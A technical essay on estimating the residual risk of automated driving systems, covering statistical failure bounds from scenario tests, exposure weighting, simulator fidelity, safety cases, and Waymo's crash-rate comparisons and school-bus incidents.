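Residual risk is the probability or rate of harm that remains after testing and correction. It depends partly on how often each situation occurs in traffic. Coverage measures only which situations the tests have exercised, and it counts a rare situation as much as a common one. A team therefore can't determine from full coverage how often the vehicle will crash, even if the ego passes every run and the simulator's results always match those on the road.

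### From coverage to a failure probability

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario. This is the chance that the system fails in a scenario picked at random from the operational distribution, which gives the frequency of each situation in real driving within the ODD. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. If the scenarios fall into n classes that don't overlap, the probability is

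θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ,

where θ₁ is the probability of failure in the first class and w₁ is that class's share of real scenarios. A coverage percentage contains neither number. The passes in each class do put an upper limit on its failure probability, but the limit can be very high.

Take the cut-in campaign with 120 cells and five runs per cell, and suppose the ego passes all 600 runs. A system with failure probability p in one cell passes five independent runs there with probability (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% at

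p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

With 95% confidence, five passes therefore show only that the system fails in less than 45% of the cut-ins in that cell. Real cut-ins don't spread evenly over the cells. If one cell, perhaps with a large gap and a small speed difference, makes up 40% of them, a system that passes every test in all 120 cells could still have an overall failure probability of 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, even if it never fails in the other 119.

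If the team instead draws the 600 cut-ins at random according to their real frequencies and the ego passes them all, the same formula gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.005.

The upper limit is now 0.5%, about 36 times lower for the same number of runs, because about 240 of the random draws fall in the common cell. A planned campaign can reach the same limit by giving that cell 240 runs and dividing the rest among the other cells in proportion to their shares. The values within each cell also have to follow their real frequencies. Myers and Saigol set a similar condition for their pass/fail method. Testers may choose how many runs each functional scenario gets, but the runs within it must represent real traffic.

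Even 0.5% is a weak result, because an ego vehicle that meets two cut-ins per hour could still fail once every 100 hours, or every 11,000 km at 110 km/h. To set a stricter target, Myers and Saigol divide the tolerable rate of harm per hour by the number of times the scenario occurs per hour. In their example, a scenario occurs on most journeys and may end in a severe outcome at most once in 10 million occurrences. A system exactly at this limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a severe outcome, so that many clean runs would not prove that the rate is below the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million clean runs.

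Two severe outcomes in 10 million runs would not prove that the system is too dangerous either. A system exactly at the limit would produce two or more in 26% of such campaigns. (The paper gives 18%, which is the probability of exactly two.)

### What the calculation assumes

These limits assume that the runs are independent. If a perfectly repeatable simulator runs the same concrete cut-in five times, the team has only one independent result, and the upper limit for the cell is 95% instead of 45%. In real driving, successive decisions on one journey are not fully independent either, because they share the same rain, road and traffic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, therefore call independence an approximation at best.

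Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned about missing detail in failure records. They consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious calculation from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic. A test report should therefore list each type of failure separately.

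The passes also apply only to the software version tested. After an update, the team has to repeat the runs or argue that the update cannot have made the system worse. A change of surroundings raises a similar question. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies it for a car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. In the paper's example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. An assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% sure for each season that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000.

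Many different sets of beliefs fit these statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, updates all of them with the test results and reports the lowest confidence that any of them yields. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this confidence to 89.9%. Only about 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, and further winter scenarios would hardly raise the confidence. The study leaves software updates to future work.

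Finally, the simulation has to be valid, because more runs do not reduce an error in the simulator itself.

### How often each situation occurs

To turn failure probabilities into a risk on the road, an analyst needs the exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets each situation. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, estimate it from real driving data. They identify the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how many times each occurs per hour, simulate the system's response and add up the expected number of undesired events. The table shows this calculation for three classes with invented figures.

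| Class | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at 15 m or more | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
| Cut-in below 15 m | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Wrong-way driver | 0.000001 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **2.7** |

Close cut-ins make up 0.1% of all cut-ins but cause about three quarters of the crashes. A full risk estimate would also weight each crash by its severity, as Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*.

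The classes that matter most have the least data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, tested how much this affects the risk estimate. They took 2,916 cut-ins from the HighD motorway recordings and described each by the two cars' speeds, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the initial distance between the cars. They then estimated how often a simulated driver would crash, using two ways of turning the recordings into a probability distribution.

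Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve around each recorded cut-in and adds the curves together. Normalizing flows use a neural network to reshape a simple bell curve until it fits the recordings. The estimated crash probability was roughly 40 times as high with kernel density estimation as with normalizing flows. The driver and the simulator were the same, so the difference came from how much probability each method gave to values at the edge of the data, where the crashes occur.

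Neither estimate is clearly right, and the true crash probability is unknown. The neural network predicted unused recordings better overall, but the bell curves did equally well or better on the extreme ones. With fewer recordings, both methods gave higher estimates. A safety case that gives only one estimate would leave out an uncertainty far larger than any random variation between simulation runs.

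Even with a single method, the recordings can limit precision more than the simulations do. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) estimated crash risk from 12,304 recorded lane changes. The upper limit on that risk was about 1.5 times as high when the calculation included the uncertainty in the recordings as when it included only simulation noise. The team can reduce this added uncertainty only by recording more traffic, not by running more simulations.

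**Rare combinations** of conditions make the remaining risk harder to estimate because analysts often have data on each condition but not on the conditions together. Suppose 1% of cut-ins have a gap below 15 m and 5% involve a speed difference above 30 km/h. If the two conditions are independent, they occur together in one of 2,000 cut-ins. Drivers who are much slower might avoid small gaps, which would make the combination rarer, or impatient drivers might misjudge both, which would make it more common. If the conditions are independent, a collection of 2,916 cut-ins would contain about 1.5 examples on average and would have a 23% chance of containing none, so it can hardly show whether they are independent.

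A team can also measure how much its whole scenario suite differs from real traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. It models some links between these conditions, such as the effect of road type on speed. Its main measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each combination's share in the suite and its share on the road. A distance of 0.05 means that no group of combinations differs in its share by more than five percentage points. Because the road shares are uncertain, the result is a range instead of a single value.

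In the study's example, the 1,600 scenarios deliberately over-represent difficult conditions, yet the reported distance is below 0.005. The calculation apparently estimates the road shares mostly from the suite's own counts, which makes close agreement almost automatic. Comparing the suite's intended shares directly with the stated road frequencies gives a distance of about 0.11. A real application needs independent traffic data. Even then, a small distance does not guarantee a good risk estimate. Leaving out a combination that occurs in one of 10,000 scenarios can change the distance by only 0.0001, but that combination may cause most of the crashes.

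The sum leaves out situations that no one has listed, but an analyst can add a term for them. For example, the Good–Turing method might estimate that 2% of real scenarios belong to types missing from the recordings. If nothing is known about how the system behaves in those scenarios, they could add up to two percentage points to the failure probability, four times the limit from the 600 random passes.

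### Planned scenarios compared with random driving

Testing also leads to repairs, so a second way to compare mileage testing with planned scenarios is by how safe the system is after repair. Zhao and colleagues show that planned scenarios do not always leave the safer system, although many engineers expect them to because these scenarios concentrate on difficult situations. In their model, adapted from general software testing, a system has one fault, any failure reveals it, and engineers then repair it without adding new faults. They treat mileage testing as a random sample of scenarios from real traffic.

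Suppose a team has 1,000 tests and 100 classes of scenario, and a fault causes a failure in 10% of the cases in one class and never in the others. If the team runs ten planned tests per class, it misses the fault with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it samples the tests at random from traffic instead, its chance of finding the fault depends on how common that class is.

| Share of the faulty class in traffic | Failures per million scenarios before testing | Expected after planned tests | Expected after random tests |
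|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 35 | 90 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 7,000 | Almost 0 |

With this even split, each class gets about 1% of the planned tests, so planned tests do better than random scenarios when the faulty class makes up less than about 1% of traffic. When the class is more common, random scenarios include it more often. If the fault is spread over all classes, planned tests do better only if each is more likely to reveal it than a random scenario is. A search tool that finds the fault more often than one time in ten would strengthen the case for planned tests.

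The comparison assumes that every test costs the same, which favours random driving on real roads, where useful scenarios are far apart. The team could also simulate scenarios drawn at random from traffic data, or split its budget between the two methods.

The number of faults found is a poor measure of the safety gained. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing ten such faults prevents one failure every 500 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 100 times as many. Fixing ten faults found by a scenario search may therefore improve safety less than fixing one found in a road test.

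Rare faults still matter in a large fleet. A fault that is rare in any one vehicle can cause about one failure a year across 5,000 vehicles in constant operation, and that failure may be fatal. A team should rank faults by how often they would occur across the fleet and how much harm they would do.

### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

The paired tests described earlier compare simulation and reality case by case. Zhao and colleagues propose an additional criterion, called risk estimation fidelity, which compares overall failure rates. A simulator meets this criterion if, at a chosen confidence level, its estimated failure rate differs from the real one by less than a chosen tolerance.

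In an invented example, the failures are near misses, the tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, or 2.25%. Given the random variation in both samples, the calculated probability that the difference is below two points is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios to 4,000 gives 102 near misses and raises the probability to 91%. The team then improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. The probability is now just over 95%, so the simulator qualifies.

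The team next runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and finds a near-miss rate of 2.83% (95% interval 2.69% to 2.98%). This interval is narrow because the simulated sample is large, but it applies only to the rate in the simulator. The estimate of the real rate is still based on 500 scenarios, and its 95% interval is about 1.8% to 5.0%.

The measure has other limits, most of which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Two similar rates can come from entirely different failures, as when the simulator produces as many false near misses as it omits real ones. The criterion also gives equal weight to false confidence and false alarms. If failures are very rare, both samples will probably contain none, and a bad simulator can qualify. Repeatedly adding data or adjusting the simulator until it passes also increases the chance that it passes by luck, so here too the team needs road data that it has held back.

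### Converting scenarios into miles

Since regulators and the public understand distances, some researchers have tried to express scenario tests as equivalent mileage. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other ways to shorten road testing, and finds no direct quantitative link between a set of scenario tests and a distance driven.

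One existing approach converts driving distance into a number of scenarios by estimating how far a car travels in an average scenario and making cautious assumptions about how much scenarios overlap and how many driving conditions are unique. Suppose an average scenario covers 500 m. The 275 million miles (443 million km) that Kalra and Paddock calculated would then correspond to about 890 million scenarios. If only a tenth of them differ in any important way, 89 million would be left.

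This gives a number of scenarios but doesn't specify which ones. A team could reach that number with easy cut-ins and have almost no evidence about close ones. If the scenarios were all extremely difficult, the team couldn't directly convert the failure rate into failures per mile. Betschinske and colleagues say that planned scenarios can replace road testing only if they cover at least as much as the road test would, and they found no published threshold for sufficient coverage.

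Test runs can be converted into an equivalent driving distance for one class of scenario at a time, if the team knows how often that class occurs on the road. Suppose the ego vehicle meets one kind of close cut-in once per 1,000 km. Then 600 representative runs contain as many of these cut-ins as 600,000 km of driving, and 600 passes limit the failures from this class to one per 200,000 km. The same runs provide no evidence about wrong-way drivers or lost cargo, so the team cannot count them as 600,000 km of general testing.

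Another way to reduce the distance is to test parts of the system separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which the complete vehicle would need about 100,000 successful stops, but component data and certain design assumptions reduce the required evidence by a factor of 100. Suppose the camera and the radar can each detect the car that cuts in, and the ego brakes if either does. If each sensor passes 1,000 tests, its probability of missing the car is below 0.3%. If their failures are independent, both miss it in fewer than nine in a million cases (0.003 × 0.003). Showing this with the complete system would take about 330,000 runs without a failure.

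The saving depends on the two sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinds both sensors in one of 10,000 cut-ins, they fail together in at least 100 of a million cut-ins, 11 times the calculated limit. The error probabilities of the two confidence statements also add up, so two limits with 95% confidence each guarantee only 90% confidence for the combination.

A third method is to estimate the probability of crashes from the distribution of near misses in ordinary driving. In the studies of this method that Betschinske and colleagues review, the results agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than waiting for crashes, but they depended heavily on how closeness was measured. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives they examined can fully replace road testing. The ratings in their review are their own judgement, and its worked example is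 an emergency braking system, which is much simpler than a complete driving system.

### Coverage in a safety case

People who use coverage can reply that they use it to search systematically for faults, not to estimate a failure probability, and that they combine it with design analysis, track tests and road data. Random sampling would almost never test a cut-in at 10 m with a speed difference of 40 km/h, but a responsible developer wants to know what happens there. Engineers also know more than the 45% limit reflects. If a system passes at 20, 30 and 40 m, they can reasonably expect it to pass at 35 m.

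This is a good defence of coverage as a way to find faults. It is less convincing as a reason to infer from a few passes that the system would pass across a whole range, because that inference assumes that the system's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested values. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this is not true in general. A small change in distance could, for example, make the software classify two cars as one. The team therefore has to support the assumption for its own system, for instance by also testing random values between the planned ones.

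The law requires a safety case but allows several kinds of evidence. Op den Camp and de Gelder distinguish three kinds of requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can provide a table of all tests with their results and pass marks, and explain how it chose the tests and how well they cover the ODD. A general requirement, such as avoiding every foreseeable and preventable collision, needs an argument about which collisions are foreseeable and which a competent driver would have prevented. For a soft requirement, such as steady driving that doesn't confuse others, the manufacturer describes how the system responds in relevant situations. The case also needs evidence that the scenario database, sampling method, simulator and track equipment are fit for purpose.

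Suppose the team wants to claim that version 5.2 avoids collisions in cut-ins at least as well as a competent and careful driver, on dry motorways by day, at up to 130 km/h. A sound case would divide this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The results in the table are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Condition the team must defend |
|---|---|---|
| The team has tested the cut-ins it identified. | Five passes in each of 120 cells | It fixed the cells and ignored values before the campaign. |
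| Collisions in ordinary cut-ins are rare. | No collision in 3,000 random draws from traffic data, so below 0.1% per cut-in with 95% confidence | The recordings match the target roads, and the runs are independent. |
| The risk from close cut-ins is acceptable. | A weighted estimate from tests that over-represent small gaps | The frequency of small gaps is known well enough. |
| A competent driver would not have done better. | The same cut-ins with a reference driver | The reference driver is a fair standard. |
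| The simulated results hold on the road. | Repeated pairs of simulated and track tests | The pairs include the most difficult speeds and gaps. |

Full coverage supports only the first row. If the safety case concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable from 100% coverage alone, an assessor should ask for the evidence in the other rows. At two cut-ins per hour, the 0.1% in the second row still allows a collision every 500 hours, so supporting a lower rate requires the weighted estimate and evidence from the system's design.

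Someone also has to decide how low the risk must be. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues organises safety arguments in goal structuring notation, which uses diagrams to link each claim to its supporting claims and evidence. The diagram shows where evidence is missing, but the practitioner found it difficult to define "safe enough" at the top of the diagram. Op den Camp and de Gelder mention two possible standards: a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, and performance at least as good as that of existing systems. A stricter standard requires more testing, because halving the acceptable rate doubles the number of clean random runs needed.

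If the evidence does not support the claim, the team can run more tests, redesign the system or narrow the claim. For example, if the random draws contain too few cut-ins above 110 km/h, the team could limit the first release to 110 km/h. It would then need to recalculate the frequencies for the smaller ODD, because a slower ego will meet different traffic, including more cars that overtake it and then cut in, and the old weights may no longer apply.

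## Comparing test evidence with safety in service

A safety case predicts how a system will behave in traffic, and the record of the released vehicles can confirm or refute that prediction. The best check on scenario testing would be to compare several systems or software versions and see whether those with higher coverage or pass rates later crashed less often. A brief search of recent research found no such study, though one may exist. The data for it are scarce because companies seldom publish pass rates and most don't publish their mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only one company has released enough data for a rigorous analysis of its crash rate. That company is their employer, Waymo, which has also described its scenario tests.

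### Tests against an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022) describes the tests that Waymo ran before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light, and measure how well the ego responds. To list these conflicts, the engineers developed a high-level scenario description language with terms for road users, their starting and final positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They went through the possible combinations, removed those that were outside the ODD or could not lead to a conflict, and checked the rest against human crash data. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

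The pass mark comes from Waymo's reference driver, a simulation of a sober driver who is watching the conflict. Its response time depends on how fast the situation develops, so it reacts sooner to a sudden lane change than to a gradual one. By contrast, the "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation No. 157 has a fixed reaction time. Waymo's reference driver also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right in each scenario and keeps the best result, which no human driver can do.

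Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the ego may not have more collisions than the reference driver, or more events with a substantial risk of serious injury. For a collision between vehicles, "substantial" means a probability of at least 5%. The system met the criterion, but the paper gives no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much. The ego can pass a group despite crashing in some scenarios where the reference driver does not, provided it does better in others. Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say they did not intend to estimate a crash rate.

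Reviewers checked the scenario database against 419 road-test events in which a test driver had taken over and a later simulation showed a collision. Although the database drew on years of development and several crash databases, it lacked 106 of these events (25%), and Waymo added scenarios for them. Many of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. The 419 events were difficult ones, so the database must be missing a much smaller share of ordinary driving.

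Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track and requires the simulator to show at least as many collisions as the track does. This guards against false confidence, but only in scenarios where the car can safely hit a soft dummy, so the track runs cover pedestrians and cyclists but not cars that cut in.

Waymo separately reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. By Waymo's account, the software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% in the role of the driver who had to respond. The attentive reference driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in the responding role, according to Kusano and colleagues. These percentages don't show whether the software or the reference driver is better, because one counts collisions and the other measures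 injury risk. The software's perfect result in the initiating role is less impressive than it sounds, because drivers who start fatal crashes are often speeding or drunk, and software that is neither prevents many of these conflicts from starting.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Two recent analyses compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the road. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

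| Analysis and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (about 77–85%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
| IIHS: serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
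| IIHS: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the first three rows are approximations calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human rate taken as exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three crashes; 58 would be expected at the human rate.

Until 2025, federal rules required operators to report contacts so slight that no ordinary driver would call the police. To decide which crashes were comparable, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, they judged that 159 would or might have been reported, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo. But the two groups used different methods and both found large reductions, so the result is hard to attribute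 to one company's choices.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The reduction is 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the IIHS analysis. Part of the difference comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it multiplies the recorded rate by 1.47. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

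Location explains another part of the difference. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Scanlon and colleagues report that human crash rates in the parts of San Francisco where the commercial service drove were over 30% above the county average. Together, the two adjustments explain a factor of about two. Most of the remaining difference is presumably because the IIHS area includes quieter suburbs. The two analyses also cover different years.

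Critics can also object to using the average driver as the standard. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, whereas the standard in the UN texts is a competent and careful driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and caution that a crash rate below the human rate doesn't by itself make a system safe. A crash rate for careful drivers alone can't be calculated, because no one records how many miles they drive.

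**Empty cars** make injuries less likely, since a robotaxi on its way to a customer has no occupants. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of several operators with human crashes of similar severity. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the automated ones. When the automated car had people on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer for the crash rate, but Jang's figure is the chance of injury once a crash has happened.

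Both benchmarks exclude motorways, so the record provides no evidence on the motorway cut-in at 110 km/h. Waymo's cities also have little snow, and the company says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately. Federal crash reports for other operators contain no mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that counts of these reports mix a system's behaviour with the size of its fleet. A company with twice as many reports as another may have driven four times as far, and so have half as many reports per mile.

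### Why a low crash rate doesn't single out the tests

Waymo's cars very probably have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of street, but this doesn't show that the 13,000 scenarios are the reason. The company also uses hazard analysis, component tests and simulations of recorded driving, and it started in limited areas before expanding. In service, the cars can request help from remote assistants. No driver is drunk or texting, and the cars are designed to keep to the speed limit. Each of these could lower the crash rate, and nobody has run a comparable fleet without the scenario tests.

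A comparison of software versions could separate the effects in principle. Suppose one version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another, with better test scores, is 20% safer and has 0.536. To detect the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, each version would have to drive about

7.84 × (0.67 + 0.536) / (0.67 − 0.536)² ≈ 527 million miles,

where 7.84 follows from the chosen confidence and chance of success. That is nearly twice the distance that all of Waymo's versions together had covered by June 2026. If the second version halved the rate, 70 million miles each would be enough, but a company rarely makes so large a step between two releases.

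Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. The collision count in the scenario tests excludes impacts to the ego vehicle's rear and impacts while it is standing still, so it largely omits front-to-rear crashes, where the reduction was smaller.

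This does not prove that testing works, because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, whatever its developer has tested. In the IIHS data, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles. A better test would be to check whether the groups in which the system most clearly beat the reference driver also had the largest reductions on the road. Waymo could do this with its own scores, at least for the common types of crash.

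### How a failure gets past the tests

Investigators can learn more about the scenarios from individual failures than from the crash rate, because they can compare each failure with the scenario list and the test results.

| Diagnosis | Sign in the company's records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the list | No test resembles the event | Add a scenario and look for similar gaps |
| Listed but badly modelled | A test exists, but something in it behaves differently from reality | Correct the model and repeat all tests that use it |
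| Tested and passed | The test reproduces the event and reports a pass | Change the criterion or test more values |

**Stopped school buses** are the best-documented case. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars over this on 17 October 2025, prompted by media reports, according to its opening record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Five weeks later, an agency official e-mailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and whether the company had developed a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

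Waymo had updated its software on 17 November. It believed its cars now handled such buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, records that Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a query from a Waymo car in Austin, and the car then drove past a school bus whose stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March, in which children were boarding. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety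 violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars.

Waymo says it has received no citation over a school bus since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. School Bus Fleet mentions thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Nobody can say whether Waymo or human drivers are worse without knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus.

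The situation was probably on Waymo's list. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for the bus at first and then drove on, so the software evidently had some response to it. Waymo has not published the tests behind its update, which makes the choice between the other two diagnoses partly guesswork. Its confidence suggests that the software passed some test. One way for that to happen is a criterion that checks only whether the car stops. The first formula below does this, while the second expresses the actual duty for a car that comes up behind the bus:

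```
eventually ( stands_still(ego) and behind(ego, bus) )

always ( stop_signals_on(bus) implies not starts_to_pass(ego, bus) )
```

A car that stops for five seconds and then drives past the flashing lights satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The January incident may also reveal a modelling error. If the tests assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly, they could not have produced the incident. The scenario has to include the assistant as an actor whose answers can be wrong, late or missing.

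Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had a much more serious failure in 2023. According to Teoh and colleagues, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. They say the crash helped to shut down the company's programme.

In a fairly ordinary test of the first part, a person suddenly appears in the ego's path and the monitor checks for a collision. But a run that ends at first contact can't show what the car does next. If a team has no scenario that continues past a collision, its scenario list is incomplete. If it has one but the simulated pedestrian always ends up clear of the car, the fault is in the model. Waymo's 2022 tests were similarly limited, because they did not estimate the risk of a third vehicle hitting the ego after the ego had stopped or swerved to avoid the first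 conflict.

In a more recent case, Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026. The child, who was nine, had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) and the NTSB both opened investigations. Waymo's list had included pedestrians who step out from behind parked and double-parked vehicles since at least 2022, so it probably covered the general situation. The car could have passed even a faithful test of this event, because Waymo's criterion allows a collision that the reference driver would also have had.

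The investigators may therefore have to ask whether the ego's speed was sensible when the scenario began. A careful driver near a school might have slowed down before any child appeared. These tests start when someone does something surprising, so comparing the ego with a reference driver that enters the scenario at the same speed can't answer that question.

### From an incident to a regression test

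Engineers can replay the recording of an incident with new software, but this tests only one set of circumstances. As soon as the new version behaves differently, the recorded traffic also no longer fits. An abstract scenario keeps the conditions that made the event dangerous and leaves the rest open. For the January bus incident, the division might look like this:

| Detail of the incident | In the abstract scenario |
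|---|---|
| The bus has stopped with its stop arms out | Fixed, because the duty depends on it |
| The ego waits and asks a remote assistant | Fixed |
| The assistant answers "No" | Open: right, wrong, late or no answer |
| Five other vehicles pass the bus | Open: any number, including none |
| Clear weather, dry road, 7:55 a.m. | Open within the ODD |

The team should check this description before using it. The monitor has to accept the original recording as an instance of the scenario, and checking the recording against the traffic rule has to show a violation. The team then generates variants and runs them with the old software. If the old version passes them all, the description or the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version would not show that the failure has been fixed.

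The team also has to decide how many variants the new version must pass. If it passes about 300 randomly drawn variants without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of such variants. The team then adds the scenario to the regression suite, the set of tests it repeats on every later version. As with shared scenario catalogues, the engineers who write the fix should not see all the variants.

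A software release that does worse in a regression test is not necessarily less safe. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Kusano and colleagues found that the old release had passed close to the pedestrian with light braking, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the group still met the criterion. This may well have been right, but it was the developer's judgement, and a safety case should record it as such.

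*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) automates part of the work for crashes. It builds scenario templates from categories in crash records, such as road type and each vehicle's movement before the crash, and uses a language model to add details from the written description. Crash records would have been little help with the school buses, because the January incident ended without a crash. NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports. A company that relies on crash reports will miss such failures unless it also checks recordings from its own cars against its traffic rules.

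### Indicators for vehicles in service

Safety performance indicators are measurements that a company or authority tracks while vehicles are in use. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count what may come before it, such as near misses and risky behaviour. TRL, a British transport research organisation, argues in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* that regulators need both. Its companion report, *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, explains that the first fleets will be too small for collisions alone to show clearly how safe the vehicles are, and proposes seven categories of event, including near-collisions.

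A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. The European Commission's October 2026 results on the SHRP2 recordings, described earlier, support two candidate indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead (which scored 0.883) and the time to collision (0.832). A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance, and 1 would be perfect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to collect data in the field.

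These scores are good, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If the distances in crashes and in normal driving both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags 20% of normal driving. Suppose one in 100,000 stretches of driving contains a crash. Among a million stretches, the indicator would flag eight of the ten crashes and about 200,000 harmless stretches. With so many false alarms, it can't pick out individual dangers. The indicator could still help compare software versions, because a rise in the flagged share from 20% to 22% would be easy to detect in a large fleet and worth investigating.

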